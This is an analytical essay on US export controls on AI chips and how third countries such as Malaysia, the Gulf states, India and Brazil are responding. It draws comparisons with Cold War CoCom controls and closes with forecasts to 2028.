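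Malaysia gave its companies more specific directions. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data centres should comply and that the government would tell all 117 approved projects the requirements once it had them, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that Johari also wanted Washington to explain the licensing procedure and the rules on serving third parties. He did not accept that Malaysian tenants had already broken the rules, saying he had seen no evidence of it.

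Malaysia began to help enforce an American blacklist six days after the United States added Megaspeed and six related companies to it. The United States was investigating Megaspeed, which is based in Singapore, over Nvidia chips. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the Malaysian trade ministry arranged for data-centre operators to be told not to host these companies, lease them space or provide them services. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) mentions a press report that one of the seven, Speedmatrix, had run Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

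Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, announced three measures on 27 November. Ministries would agree on a common position, the government would act against misuse of data centres, and officials would talk to the United States about licences. According to Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026), Hafid urged operators to find out who their customers were and what they used the computers for. Earlier in the year, Indonesian officials had raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI. They found server racks with the processors missing, which suggests nobody had installed the chips there.

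Thailand's vice-minister for commerce told an American broadcaster that the country did not want to be a transshipment hub and would examine data centres more closely. The central bank expected the American rule to have limited impact if businesses could meet its requirements, since it was not an outright ban (KSEV Radio's *Thai central bank sees limited impact from US AI chip curbs* (2026)). The Board of Investment expected no impact because its main digital investors were American, according to Bangkokbiznews' *‘BOI’ มั่นใจสหรัฐคุมส่งออกชิปไม่กระทบไทย ชี้อนุมัติโครงการคุณภาพ* (2026).

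Some of these governments were tightening their controls before the new rule. Malaysia began requiring permits for exports and transshipments of American AI chips in July 2025. On 12 November 2026, four days before the United States announced its rule, AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reported that Malaysia was considering a law to monitor how data centres used powerful chips. American pressure still seems the best explanation for these steps, because Malaysia was then under scrutiny over whether companies were using the country to get around earlier US restrictions. The November rule and the blacklist probably made Malaysia act faster and more publicly.

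Thailand had more reasons of its own to regulate data centres. A new policy board was due to meet on 4 September to bring data-centre oversight together, amid a debate about public support for the industry and its use of resources (The Nation Thailand, *Thailand tackles data centre loopholes amid divided views*, 2026). In November the finance ministry said that the American conditions might slow chip purchases but would help put the sector in order, according to the Thai news site Posttoday (2026). The government would probably have regulated data centres more closely anyway, though perhaps without checking for Chinese customers.

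### Nvidia's halt and the investment at stake

By 26 November, Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturers had told customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand that Nvidia was not allowing shipments of their servers. This was stricter than the rule, which permits such sales with a licence. A later article, Antara News' *US ready to build secure AI export framework with Indonesia* (2026), dates Nvidia's order to 29 November, but Antara had already reported the halt on 27 November. It was still unclear on 1 December whether the halt was temporary.

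Malaysia has the most to lose. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data-centre investment since 2021. In the first nine months of 2026, the government approved another 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) for data centres and cloud computing, which was 35.2 percent of all the investment it approved. A long halt would therefore have effects well beyond the data-centre industry, although approved projects do not always go ahead.

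A former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen" because of the rules. Some of it might never have been built even without them. According to the manager, operators reserved large amounts of electricity before they had customers, and set aside half of it for Chinese ones. They wanted to fix the price early, and expected profits large enough to cover any penalty for electricity they did not use.

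Electricity supply may also limit construction, regardless of US policy. The 117 Malaysian projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, more than Peninsular Malaysia's peak demand in 2024. If only half are built, chip controls will be one of several possible reasons.

The share of data centre capacity linked to China is uncertain, and *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand's Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders*, a 2026 article in Thailand Business News, puts it at 32–63 percent. At the lower figure, most projects could continue without Chinese business, but at the higher one many would need new customers. Samuel Tan, a property consultant in Johor, said investors had become more selective but had not left.

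According to a second Bangkokbiznews article (2026), Thailand's commerce ministry argued that the country's exposure was small because the United States supplied only 0.7 percent of its chip imports. That share is a poor measure of the rule's effect, because American re-export controls also cover Nvidia chips that arrive from Taiwan or inside servers assembled elsewhere. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) identifies the restrictions on serving Chinese companies as the main risk.

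American cloud companies could gain customers in Thailand, according to an industry source in The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). Unlike the American companies, local operators are not exempt from licensing, and they have to pay for staff and systems to check their customers. The source expected some businesses to choose an American provider because its supply of the latest chips could be more certain.

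### What the Gulf states traded for chips

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have bargained more openly. Since October 2023, American companies have needed licences to send them advanced AI chips. In late 2023 the Emirati AI company G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware to protect its access to American technology, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company. This is good evidence that controls influenced a buyer's choice of supplier, since G42 had worked with Chinese companies and said it was ending this work because of the conflict with its American partners.

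President Trump visited the UAE in May 2025, and the two governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of electricity. The UAE promised to align its security rules with American ones and to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home. A preliminary agreement reportedly allowed it to import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

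Actual permission came more slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. That was about a third of G42's reported yearly share. Humain had said it would not buy equipment from Huawei.

Even these smaller numbers were generous by the standards of the Diffusion Rule. If each chip had only the rating of the slightly older B200, one company's allowance would come to:

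*35,000 × 36,000 = 1.26 billion TPP*

One Emirati company received permission in a single decision to buy about 60 percent more computing power than the three-year quota for an entire middle-tier country, which was 790 million TPP (total processing performance).

Chips authorised for export may not have arrived. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under earlier licences, or roughly 6,800 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). It also had permission to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s. These chips belonged to an American company, but Emirati customers could rent them.

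The need for licences explains the Gulf states' security promises better than their interest in AI. The UAE adopted a national AI strategy in 2017, long before it needed licences for these chips. It also had cheap energy and ample capital, and wanted income from sources other than oil. Without the controls, it would probably still have built large data centres, but with more Chinese equipment and fewer American conditions.

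The United States now wants to offer other countries similar access. An executive order in July 2025 created a program to export complete American AI systems, including chips, models and software. On 1 December 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, told journalists that he looked forward to working with Singapore, Indonesia and their neighbours on secure exports of such systems, and that only trusted partners would keep their access. Nvidia was not shipping to Indonesia at the time, so his audience in Jakarta had reason to ask what a country must do to be trusted.

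### Chinese chips

Malaysia briefly appeared to be the first foreign country with a national project based on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 of them by the end of 2026. The minister's office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry said the project belonged to a private company, not the government. Less than a week before the announcement, BIS had warned that using Ascend chips could break American law. The timing suggests that the warning made the government more cautious, though confusion within the government may also have contributed to the withdrawal. The announcement is not evidence that any chips were delivered.

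Huawei also had few chips to spare. A senior Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all would go to Chinese companies. American officials had an interest in making Huawei look weak, but the estimate was consistent with a shortage of chips among Chinese companies. If Huawei had exported a tenth of those 200,000 chips, 20,000 would have gone abroad. G42 alone later received permission to buy the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia chips, which were much faster.

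In 2025, Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, could perform an estimated 780 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,500, roughly four fifths of an H100's and a third of a B200's. Buyers can make up for slower chips by using more of them, if they have enough electricity and can get enough chips. They may also need to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips. A buyer who could get B200s on reasonable terms would therefore have had little reason to choose Huawei.

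The November 2026 rule could change that calculation for Chinese cloud companies in Southeast Asia. The Thai industry source expected that some might turn to Chinese-made chips because expanding with American ones would be harder. This forecast concerns Chinese companies operating abroad, which might switch without any Thai company or ministry choosing a Chinese supplier.

### Chinese models

Chinese AI models are much easier to obtain than Chinese chips. Several Chinese companies release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. In November 2025 AI Singapore, a national research program, released a version of its Southeast Asian language model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Earlier versions were built on models from Meta and Google. Singapore had access to American chips and models at the time, so chip controls do not explain the choice. A more likely reason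 is Qwen's quality in Asian languages.

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) also recommends open-weight models, but as one form of protection against the sudden withdrawal of models. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy.

How much a user gives up by relying on an open model depends on the task. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. The tests measured its ability to attack computer systems, a skill that also helps defenders find their own weaknesses. In a 32-step exercise on a simulated company network, the model reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the exercise in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed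 models completed it six or seven times.

Kimi K3 did worse on a harder test, in which models had to turn 41 recent flaws in browser software into working attacks. It never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so for about 20 of the flaws. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have seen a smaller difference. These results cover only cyber security and may not apply to translation or office work.

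Open models still need chips. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, they fill 2.8 terabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the minimum is:

*2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 H100s*

Running a good open model takes far fewer chips than the tens of thousands that companies use to train leading models, though a service with many users would need more than a small one. Even a modest public data centre could manage it. Chip controls therefore do much less to stop a country from running a good open model than from training its own. A country can also run Chinese models on Nvidia chips, without buying any Chinese hardware. However, Woodward and Rogoyski warn that relying on open models leaves a country more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

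### Public computing projects

India approved its main AI program, the IndiaAI Mission, in March 2024, with a budget of about 104 billion rupees (then $1.25 billion). By September 2025 it offered researchers and start-ups access to about 38,000 AI processors. Private companies own the processors, and the government subsidises their use. Even if all of them had been as powerful as an H100, they would have used only about three quarters of the country quota in the Diffusion Rule.

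India planned the program ten months before that rule, when it needed no licence for these chips. The program seems to have been mainly a response to cost, since it makes foreign chips cheaper for Indian users instead of replacing them. The processors come mostly from American companies, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel. Given India's history, fear of future restrictions may also have played some part.

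India's separate effort to make chips is also older than the American controls on AI chips. The government began a large subsidy program in December 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. Tata Electronics is building a factory in Gujarat with the Taiwanese company Powerchip. The factory's most advanced planned process is 28-nanometre, which leading manufacturers introduced in about 2011. Such chips are useful in cars and household appliances, but the factory could not make anything like an H100. India is stronger in design, and many engineers there design advanced chips for foreign companies, which own the designs.

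Brazil announced an AI plan in July 2024, worth 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years. One aim was to make Santos Dumont, a national research computer, one of the five most powerful in the world. In September 2025 the government offered tax relief on data-centre equipment to companies that used clean energy and reserved some capacity for Brazilian customers. Industrial policy and Brazil's supply of renewable electricity explain these decisions better than chip controls do. Brazil announced the plan six months before it appeared in the middle tier and more than two years before it joined the list of five countries. The November rule may now slow the plan.

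Brazil has a weaker chip industry than India. Its state-owned chipmaker, Ceitec, made simple products such as electronic tags for cattle. The government ordered Ceitec's liquidation in 2020 and reversed the decision in 2023. Neither Ceitec nor the new data centres would help much if Brazil could not import AI chips.

Switzerland has come closer to an independent AI model. Its public supercomputer Alps, inaugurated in September 2024, contains more than 10,000 Nvidia processors. Switzerland was in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, but it had planned Alps years earlier. Swiss universities used Alps to train Apertus, an open model released in September 2025. They published its training methods as well as its weights, but they could not have trained it at that scale without American chips.

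Indonesia's data centres are growing, but one of its deputy ministers said in July 2026 that the country was "nowhere" in the global AI supply chain (Juwita, 2026, *Indonesia 'nowhere' in global AI supply chain, deputy minister says*). Woodward and Rogoyski report that two countries control about 90 percent of the computing power used to develop and run the most advanced systems, citing the Sovereign AI Index that the Center for a New American Security published in April 2026. A data centre's location can be a poor guide to who controls its computers, since an American company may own those in Johor or Abu Dhabi.

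Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can realistically control how they run AI models, what data they use and what rules apply, but can't keep training models at the leaders' pace. The cost of keeping up grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, so after three years it is 8 to 43 times as high. A government that could just afford to match the leaders when it approved a project would be far behind before a typical five-year budget ran out, even if it could buy every chip it wanted.

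## Which Cold War side effects are likely to recur

Only some of the conditions that produced the Cold War effects on countries between the blocs exist for AI chips. Most third countries again rely on American technology that they can't easily replace, so many will probably comply with American rules. Large countries will find it much harder to build their own alternatives than India did with PARAM. The main uncertainty is how soon China can sell good chips abroad in large numbers.

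### Dependence and compliance

Sweden agreed to restrict its own exports in 1951 after American supplies had slowed, because it could not easily replace them. The same kind of dependence now exists in Malaysia, where data-centre operators rely heavily on Nvidia and the government began helping to enforce an American blacklist within a week.

Governments will comply less quietly with chip controls than they did with Cold War controls. The Swedish understanding was unofficial and largely hidden from customers, but a government that has to instruct more than a hundred data-centre projects can hardly hide its cooperation. It can still decline to endorse or criticise the American rule, as Singapore did.

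American leverage also depends on other supplier countries. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, notes that firms in several countries design the chips, manufacture them and make the factory equipment. The United States negotiates with these countries one at a time, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of CoCom with the controls on China. CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once. If Taiwan or the Netherlands stopped cooperating, third countries might gain another supplier, but neither has shown much sign of doing so.

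### Rewards that governments can rely on

Finland and Switzerland accepted controls in return for faster licensing under section 5(k), while critics in Singapore objected to a memorandum that offered no similar benefit. The Gulf states have since made a bargain like Finland's, accepting controls in return for permission to buy tens of thousands of chips. The five countries named in November 2026 have no published terms for getting off the list, so they have reason to comply but less reason to adopt American-style controls of their own.

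A government also has to believe that the reward will last. In less than two years, the United States announced country quotas, cancelled them, relaxed controls on sales to China and restricted chip rentals. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such inconsistency makes short- and medium-term decisions deeply uncertain for America's partners. A data centre takes years to plan and pay for, so a promise of chips is worth much less if the policy might change before the centre is built.

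SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) argues that CoCom offered partners economic benefits to offset their losses, whereas the United States now imposes tariffs on them and prefers one-time deals. This contrast is weaker for the neutral countries. Switzerland received no direct American aid but still cut its exports to keep its licences. The United States can therefore probably get basic compliance without offering much in return, but it may have to offer more if it wants governments to write and enforce their own controls.

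### Huawei as a rival seller

India chose the Soviet MiG-21 over Western fighter aircraft, but the Soviet Union had no comparable alternative to Western supercomputers. Two Russian institutes even bought India's PARAM supercomputers. The history of computer controls therefore includes no case where the rival bloc had a good alternative to sell.

Huawei now wants to be that alternative. Stan (2026), in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters*, describes an offer of 2,008 chips to the Egyptian government. Huawei proposed 1,408 of its new Ascend 950 series for training models and 600 others for running them. A completed sale would have been the first confirmed export of Ascend chips. If each had the rating of Huawei's older 910C, the whole order would come to:

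*2,008 × 12,500 ≈ 25 million TPP*

Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single buyer in a middle-tier country could have imported slightly more than that every year without a licence.

The US State Department tried to put together a competing bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that Egypt then announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data centre using Nvidia technology. This resembles Kennedy's attempt to prevent the MiG-21 sale, except that Egypt took the American product. American diplomacy may not be the only reason, since Tanner's *Vodafone, Cassava and Elsewedy Electric form Africa Data Centers Egypt* names three companies, none of them American, as partners in what appears to be the same project.

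Malaysia has not yet decided whether to use Huawei's 910C chip. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in September 2026 the government was leaning towards the chip for a national AI project worth 2 billion ringgit (about $494 million) but had signed nothing. Choosing it would defy an American warning against its use, a threat that no buyer of a MiG had to consider. Nvidia has since halted shipments to Malaysia, which may have made Huawei more attractive, but Malaysia also has more to lose by provoking Washington.

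Huawei is also looking for buyers elsewhere. *Huawei's Ascend AI chips target South Korea in new Nvidia challenge* (Chen, 2026) reports plans for a South Korean launch in late 2026, and *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026) reports interest in Latin America. Such plans show that Huawei wants to export, but they are weak evidence that it can, since it had been seeking foreign buyers for more than a year without completing a sale.

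The supply of Chinese AI chips may soon be less of a problem than it was in 2025, when American officials put Huawei's output at no more than 200,000. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) expect China to be able to print millions of high-end logic dies in 2026. A logic die is the piece of silicon that does the calculations, and it needs memory and packaging before it can be used. The United States has restricted sales of the fastest memory to China since December 2024, which may help explain why Huawei was still making the Ascend 950 in limited numbers in September 2026. Fedasiuk and Torres are also arguing for tighter controls, which gives them a reason to stress China's progress.

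Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027, but the company still trails Nvidia's best products, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Chinese customers will probably take most of the early supply. A large shift by third countries to Chinese chips is therefore unlikely before 2028 but realistically possible after that.

### Parts on the open market

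Indian engineers built PARAM by connecting ordinary processors that they could buy abroad. The equivalent parts for an AI supercomputer are the chips that the United States controls. A country could try using weaker chips instead. Suppose it bought chips rated just under 4,800 TPP, the main limit for data-centre chips, and wanted the combined rating of the 16,000 H100s that Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model:

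*16,000 × 15,824 ÷ 4,800 ≈ 53,000 chips*

A buyer using chips below the US limits would need more than three times as many, along with more electricity and more connections between them. Chinese companies have accepted a similar disadvantage. An expert quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now* estimated that a Chinese company might need at least 3,000 of Nvidia's weaker H800 chips to match 1,000 H100s. But US rules also cover some slower chips that have high performance for their size, so the buyer would have trouble finding 53,000 modern chips below the limits.

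Domestic substitution will work better for smaller systems. A few dozen H100s can run a good open model, and a larger number of weaker chips could do the same work more slowly. Serving many users divides easily across chips because one user's request does not depend on another's. India's parallel computers also performed best on problems that divided easily.

Manufacturing the chips is more like building India's cryogenic engine. Only a few organisations know how to do it, and much of their knowledge comes from experience that a buyer cannot get from drawings. Delay also does more harm in chipmaking. India's engine was still useful when it finally worked in 2014, because satellites still needed the same kind of push into orbit. A factory that took as long to match today's best chips would make products few people wanted.

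### Limits that become outdated

In the 1990s, officials repeatedly raised the MTOPS limits as ordinary computers overtook them. The limit for AI chips, by contrast, is already well below the performance of standard data-centre products. Nvidia's B200 has seven and a half times the TPP at which the strictest controls begin.

The chip controls already affect ordinary civilian users in the five named countries, even before chips improve. Holding the open model Kimi K3 takes 35 H100s, which have a combined TPP of about 554,000. That is 2 percent of what one Brazilian buyer could have imported each year under the repealed exception for small orders. A Brazilian hospital would now apparently need a licence for these chips.

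The limit on renting chips to Chinese companies will bind more data centres over time. If the next generation of chips improves on the B200 by as much as the B200 improved on the H100, the number of chips allowed will fall from 333 to about 146. Operators that serve only a few Chinese customers would then have to count chips and check ownership too. BIS could prevent this by raising the limit regularly, as its predecessor did in the 1990s, but manufacturers were pressing for increases then. Nvidia has a similar interest in a higher limit, while American cloud companies may have less interest, since some of the burden falls on their foreign competitors.

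### Using chips from a distance

A Chinese company can use chips in Johor remotely, whereas a machine tool or a rocket engine was useful only to whoever had it. Southeast Asian governments therefore have to monitor data-centre customers as well as shipments through their ports. The closest Cold War precedent is the supervision of India's weather computer, which had a single permitted user.

Renting also helps third countries. The Indian Institute of Science waited years after the United States held up its Cray supercomputer. Many universities can now rent American chips within days, even if they could not get a licence to buy them. Denial will affect these universities less, and their governments may face less pressure to build a domestic alternative.

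China can also sell remote access. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to foreign customers on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Huawei says it designed the system to keep a training job running for 40 days and recover from failures within 10 minutes. A foreign customer can try the service without building a data centre or learning to maintain Chinese hardware. But the American warning about Ascend chips covers use as well as purchase, so renting may carry some of the same legal risk.

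### Countries that trade heavily with both sides

The Warsaw Pact never accounted for more than 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, but China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to the SAIS Observer, 145 countries trade more with China than with the United States. Many third countries are therefore closer to Finland's position than to Sweden's, and American officials may again have to limit their pressure, this time for fear of pushing a country towards China.

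China also has ways to retaliate that the Soviet Union lacked. It supplies most of the world's graphite, gallium and several other critical minerals. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, it has told South Korea not to export equipment containing Chinese rare-earth minerals to American military contractors. This is in effect a re-export control. A country could end up having to promise the United States not to pass on American chips and China not to pass on Chinese minerals.

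Chinese pressure should make governments more careful about adopting American controls openly. It probably won't stop them from applying the controls while they need American chips, because they can present their measures as action against smuggling or fraud.

### AI risk as a reason for control

CoCom's members wanted to keep technology from a military rival. Governments may now also restrict AI because they consider some systems dangerous no matter who uses them. The June 2026 directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models was apparently a response to the models' ability to attack computer systems, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain.

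Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe another way fear of AI could affect third countries. If governments agreed to limit the training of dangerous models, they would need to check on every country with enough chips to break the agreement. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls make this easier by keeping chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. By that reasoning, a shortage of chips in third countries would help achieve the policy's goal, whereas CoCom's officials regarded the harm to neutrals as a drawback.

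Third countries might get chips in return for inspections. The nearest precedent is the 2008 nuclear deal, in which India got uranium by opening more of its reactors to inspectors. Chip inspections could cover fairly small facilities, since Scher and Thiergart warn that someone could split a large training run among sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. Switzerland's Alps computer has twice that many chips.

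So far this argument has had little visible influence on chip rules. BIS justified the November rule mainly by citing Chinese access. It has also permitted H200 sales to China, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of limiting dangerous AI everywhere.

### Whether tiers hold countries or drive them away

Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the AI Diffusion Rule as a trade in which countries would get American chips and the United States would get technology standards and protections. On this view, a middle tier keeps countries in the American system because they can improve their access by cooperating. Finland's 1987 agreement is the best historical support for this view. G42's decision to phase out Chinese hardware is also consistent with it, although that decision came before the tiers and concerned one company.

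Critics thought the tiers would have the opposite effect. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued this soon after the rule came out. CSIS warned of a "slow, deliberate, and accumulative drift away from U.S. control" as middle-tier countries built cheaper systems that were good enough for their needs. The rule added to their incentive to do so because it controlled the weights of some advanced models but exempted any that their developers published.

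Cold War history offers more support for a gradual drift away from American suppliers than for a sudden move to the rival bloc. Swedish manufacturers looked for ways to design out American parts, and a Korean company bought its lasers from Germany after repeated delays. India's purchase of Soviet submarines is one of the few cases in which Western refusals clearly helped the other bloc. Buyers more often turned to another Western supplier, such as Britain for Jaguar aircraft or France for nuclear fuel.

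That middle option is largely missing for AI chips. American re-export controls cover advanced chips from Taiwan, and no European company sells a close substitute for Nvidia's. A buyer who is denied chips can wait, rent computing power or turn to China. Having so few alternatives makes buyers more likely to comply while Chinese chips are scarce and inferior, but the same restrictions could send China more customers once its chips improve. China's open models are already good and free to download, so the shift toward China will probably start with them.

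In *H200*, Lewis cites two cases in which buyers built their own products. After the United States refused to sell Turkey drones, Turkish companies developed cheaper ones and became exporters. After it restricted satellite exports, the European Union subsidised its own component makers, and some manufacturers advertised products as free of American controls. Both cases support the critics, but drones, unlike advanced AI chips, do not require a factory at the limit of what anyone can manufacture, and Europe already had a strong space industry.

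### Testing the comparisons with CoCom

*Hard Then, Harder Now* draws three lessons from CoCom: control lists tend to grow, targets find ways around them, and disputes among partners weaken enforcement. The first is too simple as a forecast, because CoCom's list more than tripled between 1949 and 1952 and then shrank by more than half by 1958, and the United States loosened its limits on computer exports throughout the late 1990s. Lists seem to grow in crises and shrink when commercial pressure is stronger. Chip controls have both tightened and loosened since 2025, which may be worse for a buyer planning a data centre than a steady expansion.

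The second lesson matters to third countries mainly because China has made better use of foreign technology than the Soviet Union did. Soviet planners acquired a lot of Western equipment but struggled to spread it through their economy. Chinese companies have turned imported technology into competitive exports of solar cells and batteries, so China is much more likely than the Soviet Union was to become an alternative supplier of computers.

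The third lesson raises doubts about using country lists to stop leaks. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* calls enforcement CoCom's weak point. In the best-known violation, companies from two member countries, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway, sold the Soviet Union machinery that it used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had refused at first but reconsidered after learning that French companies were selling similar equipment. A future smuggler may likewise choose a country that needs no licence over one on the American list.

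Lewis compares chip controls with the MTOPS limits. He says, and the record confirms, that faster chips kept making the limits obsolete and that buyers could get around them by combining weaker chips. He also says officials had to update the limits to keep up with foreign availability, but GAO found very few foreign sales to tier 3. Most of the pressure to update the limits came from improving American processors, which anyone could connect into a cluster. The comparison therefore understates the risk from China, which is trying to sell complete systems, and overstates how easily a third country could build its own from unrestricted parts.

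### Forecasts for four kinds of country

These forecasts run to the end of 2028. They assume that the United States keeps roughly the same kind of controls and that there is no war over Taiwan, which would disrupt everyone's chip supply.

| Kind of country | Forecast | Confidence | Sign that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre hubs, such as Malaysia and Singapore | Governments keep helping to enforce American rules, and Chinese chips remain a small part of the market | 80% | A government tells operators to ignore American licence rules, or a leading local operator fills a large data centre with Chinese chips |
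| Large states with engineering bases, such as India and Brazil | They build computers and models with foreign chips but make no competitive AI chip at home | 95% | A domestic factory sells thousands of chips rated as high as an H100 |
| Rich energy exporters, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | They accept American safeguards and keep Chinese chips out of their main AI data centres | 75% | G42 or Humain places a large order with Huawei |
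| Poor importers with little bargaining power | Most rent computing power, and at least three governments run a public AI service on Chinese chips | 60% | Fewer than three such services are operating by the end of 2028 |

The hubs have the clearest reason to comply, because a long interruption in Nvidia's supply would threaten investments they have already approved. They may still buy some Chinese chips as insurance. Malaysia's 2-billion-ringgit AI project is worth only 1.6 percent of the data-centre and cloud investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026, so choosing Huawei for it would not contradict the forecast. It would still be a warning sign, especially if the United States did not respond and other governments concluded that it would not act on its legal threat.

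India's planned factory is about fifteen years behind the leading manufacturers, and Brazil is further back, so confidence in the second forecast is high. It is much less certain whether controls will speed up their domestic programs. India and Brazil are a useful comparison because only Brazil now needs licences for these chips. If Brazil increases its spending on chip design and manufacturing much faster than India over the next two years, denial will be a plausible cause. Brazil might instead tighten its export controls to get off the list, as it did before joining the MTCR, but BIS would first have to tell it what was required.

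The energy exporters can offer the United States money, electricity and security promises, and in return they receive better chips than Huawei can sell them. Their cooperation is limited, since their deals with Chinese technology companies can continue alongside American data centres. Lee found dozens of such deals with Saudi or Emirati partners since 2018, many of them for surveillance and smart cities. The largest with a published value was a $206 million joint venture. The bargain is most likely to fail if American officials delay licences or demand the removal of Chinese technology unrelated to AI chips.

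Poor importers are the hardest to predict because most documented Cold War cases involve countries that could bargain with an industry, a location or an alliance. Egypt is poor by Gulf standards, but it controls the Suez Canal and had a Chinese bid. Smaller countries will seldom get a competing American offer. Their hospitals and ministries can rent the computing they need, and price will probably matter more to them than having the newest chips. Huawei's cloud service could suit them if the United States does not enforce its warning on such small users. Confidence in this forecast is low because Huawei may have too few chips to spare, and American cloud companies could win these customers by cutting prices.
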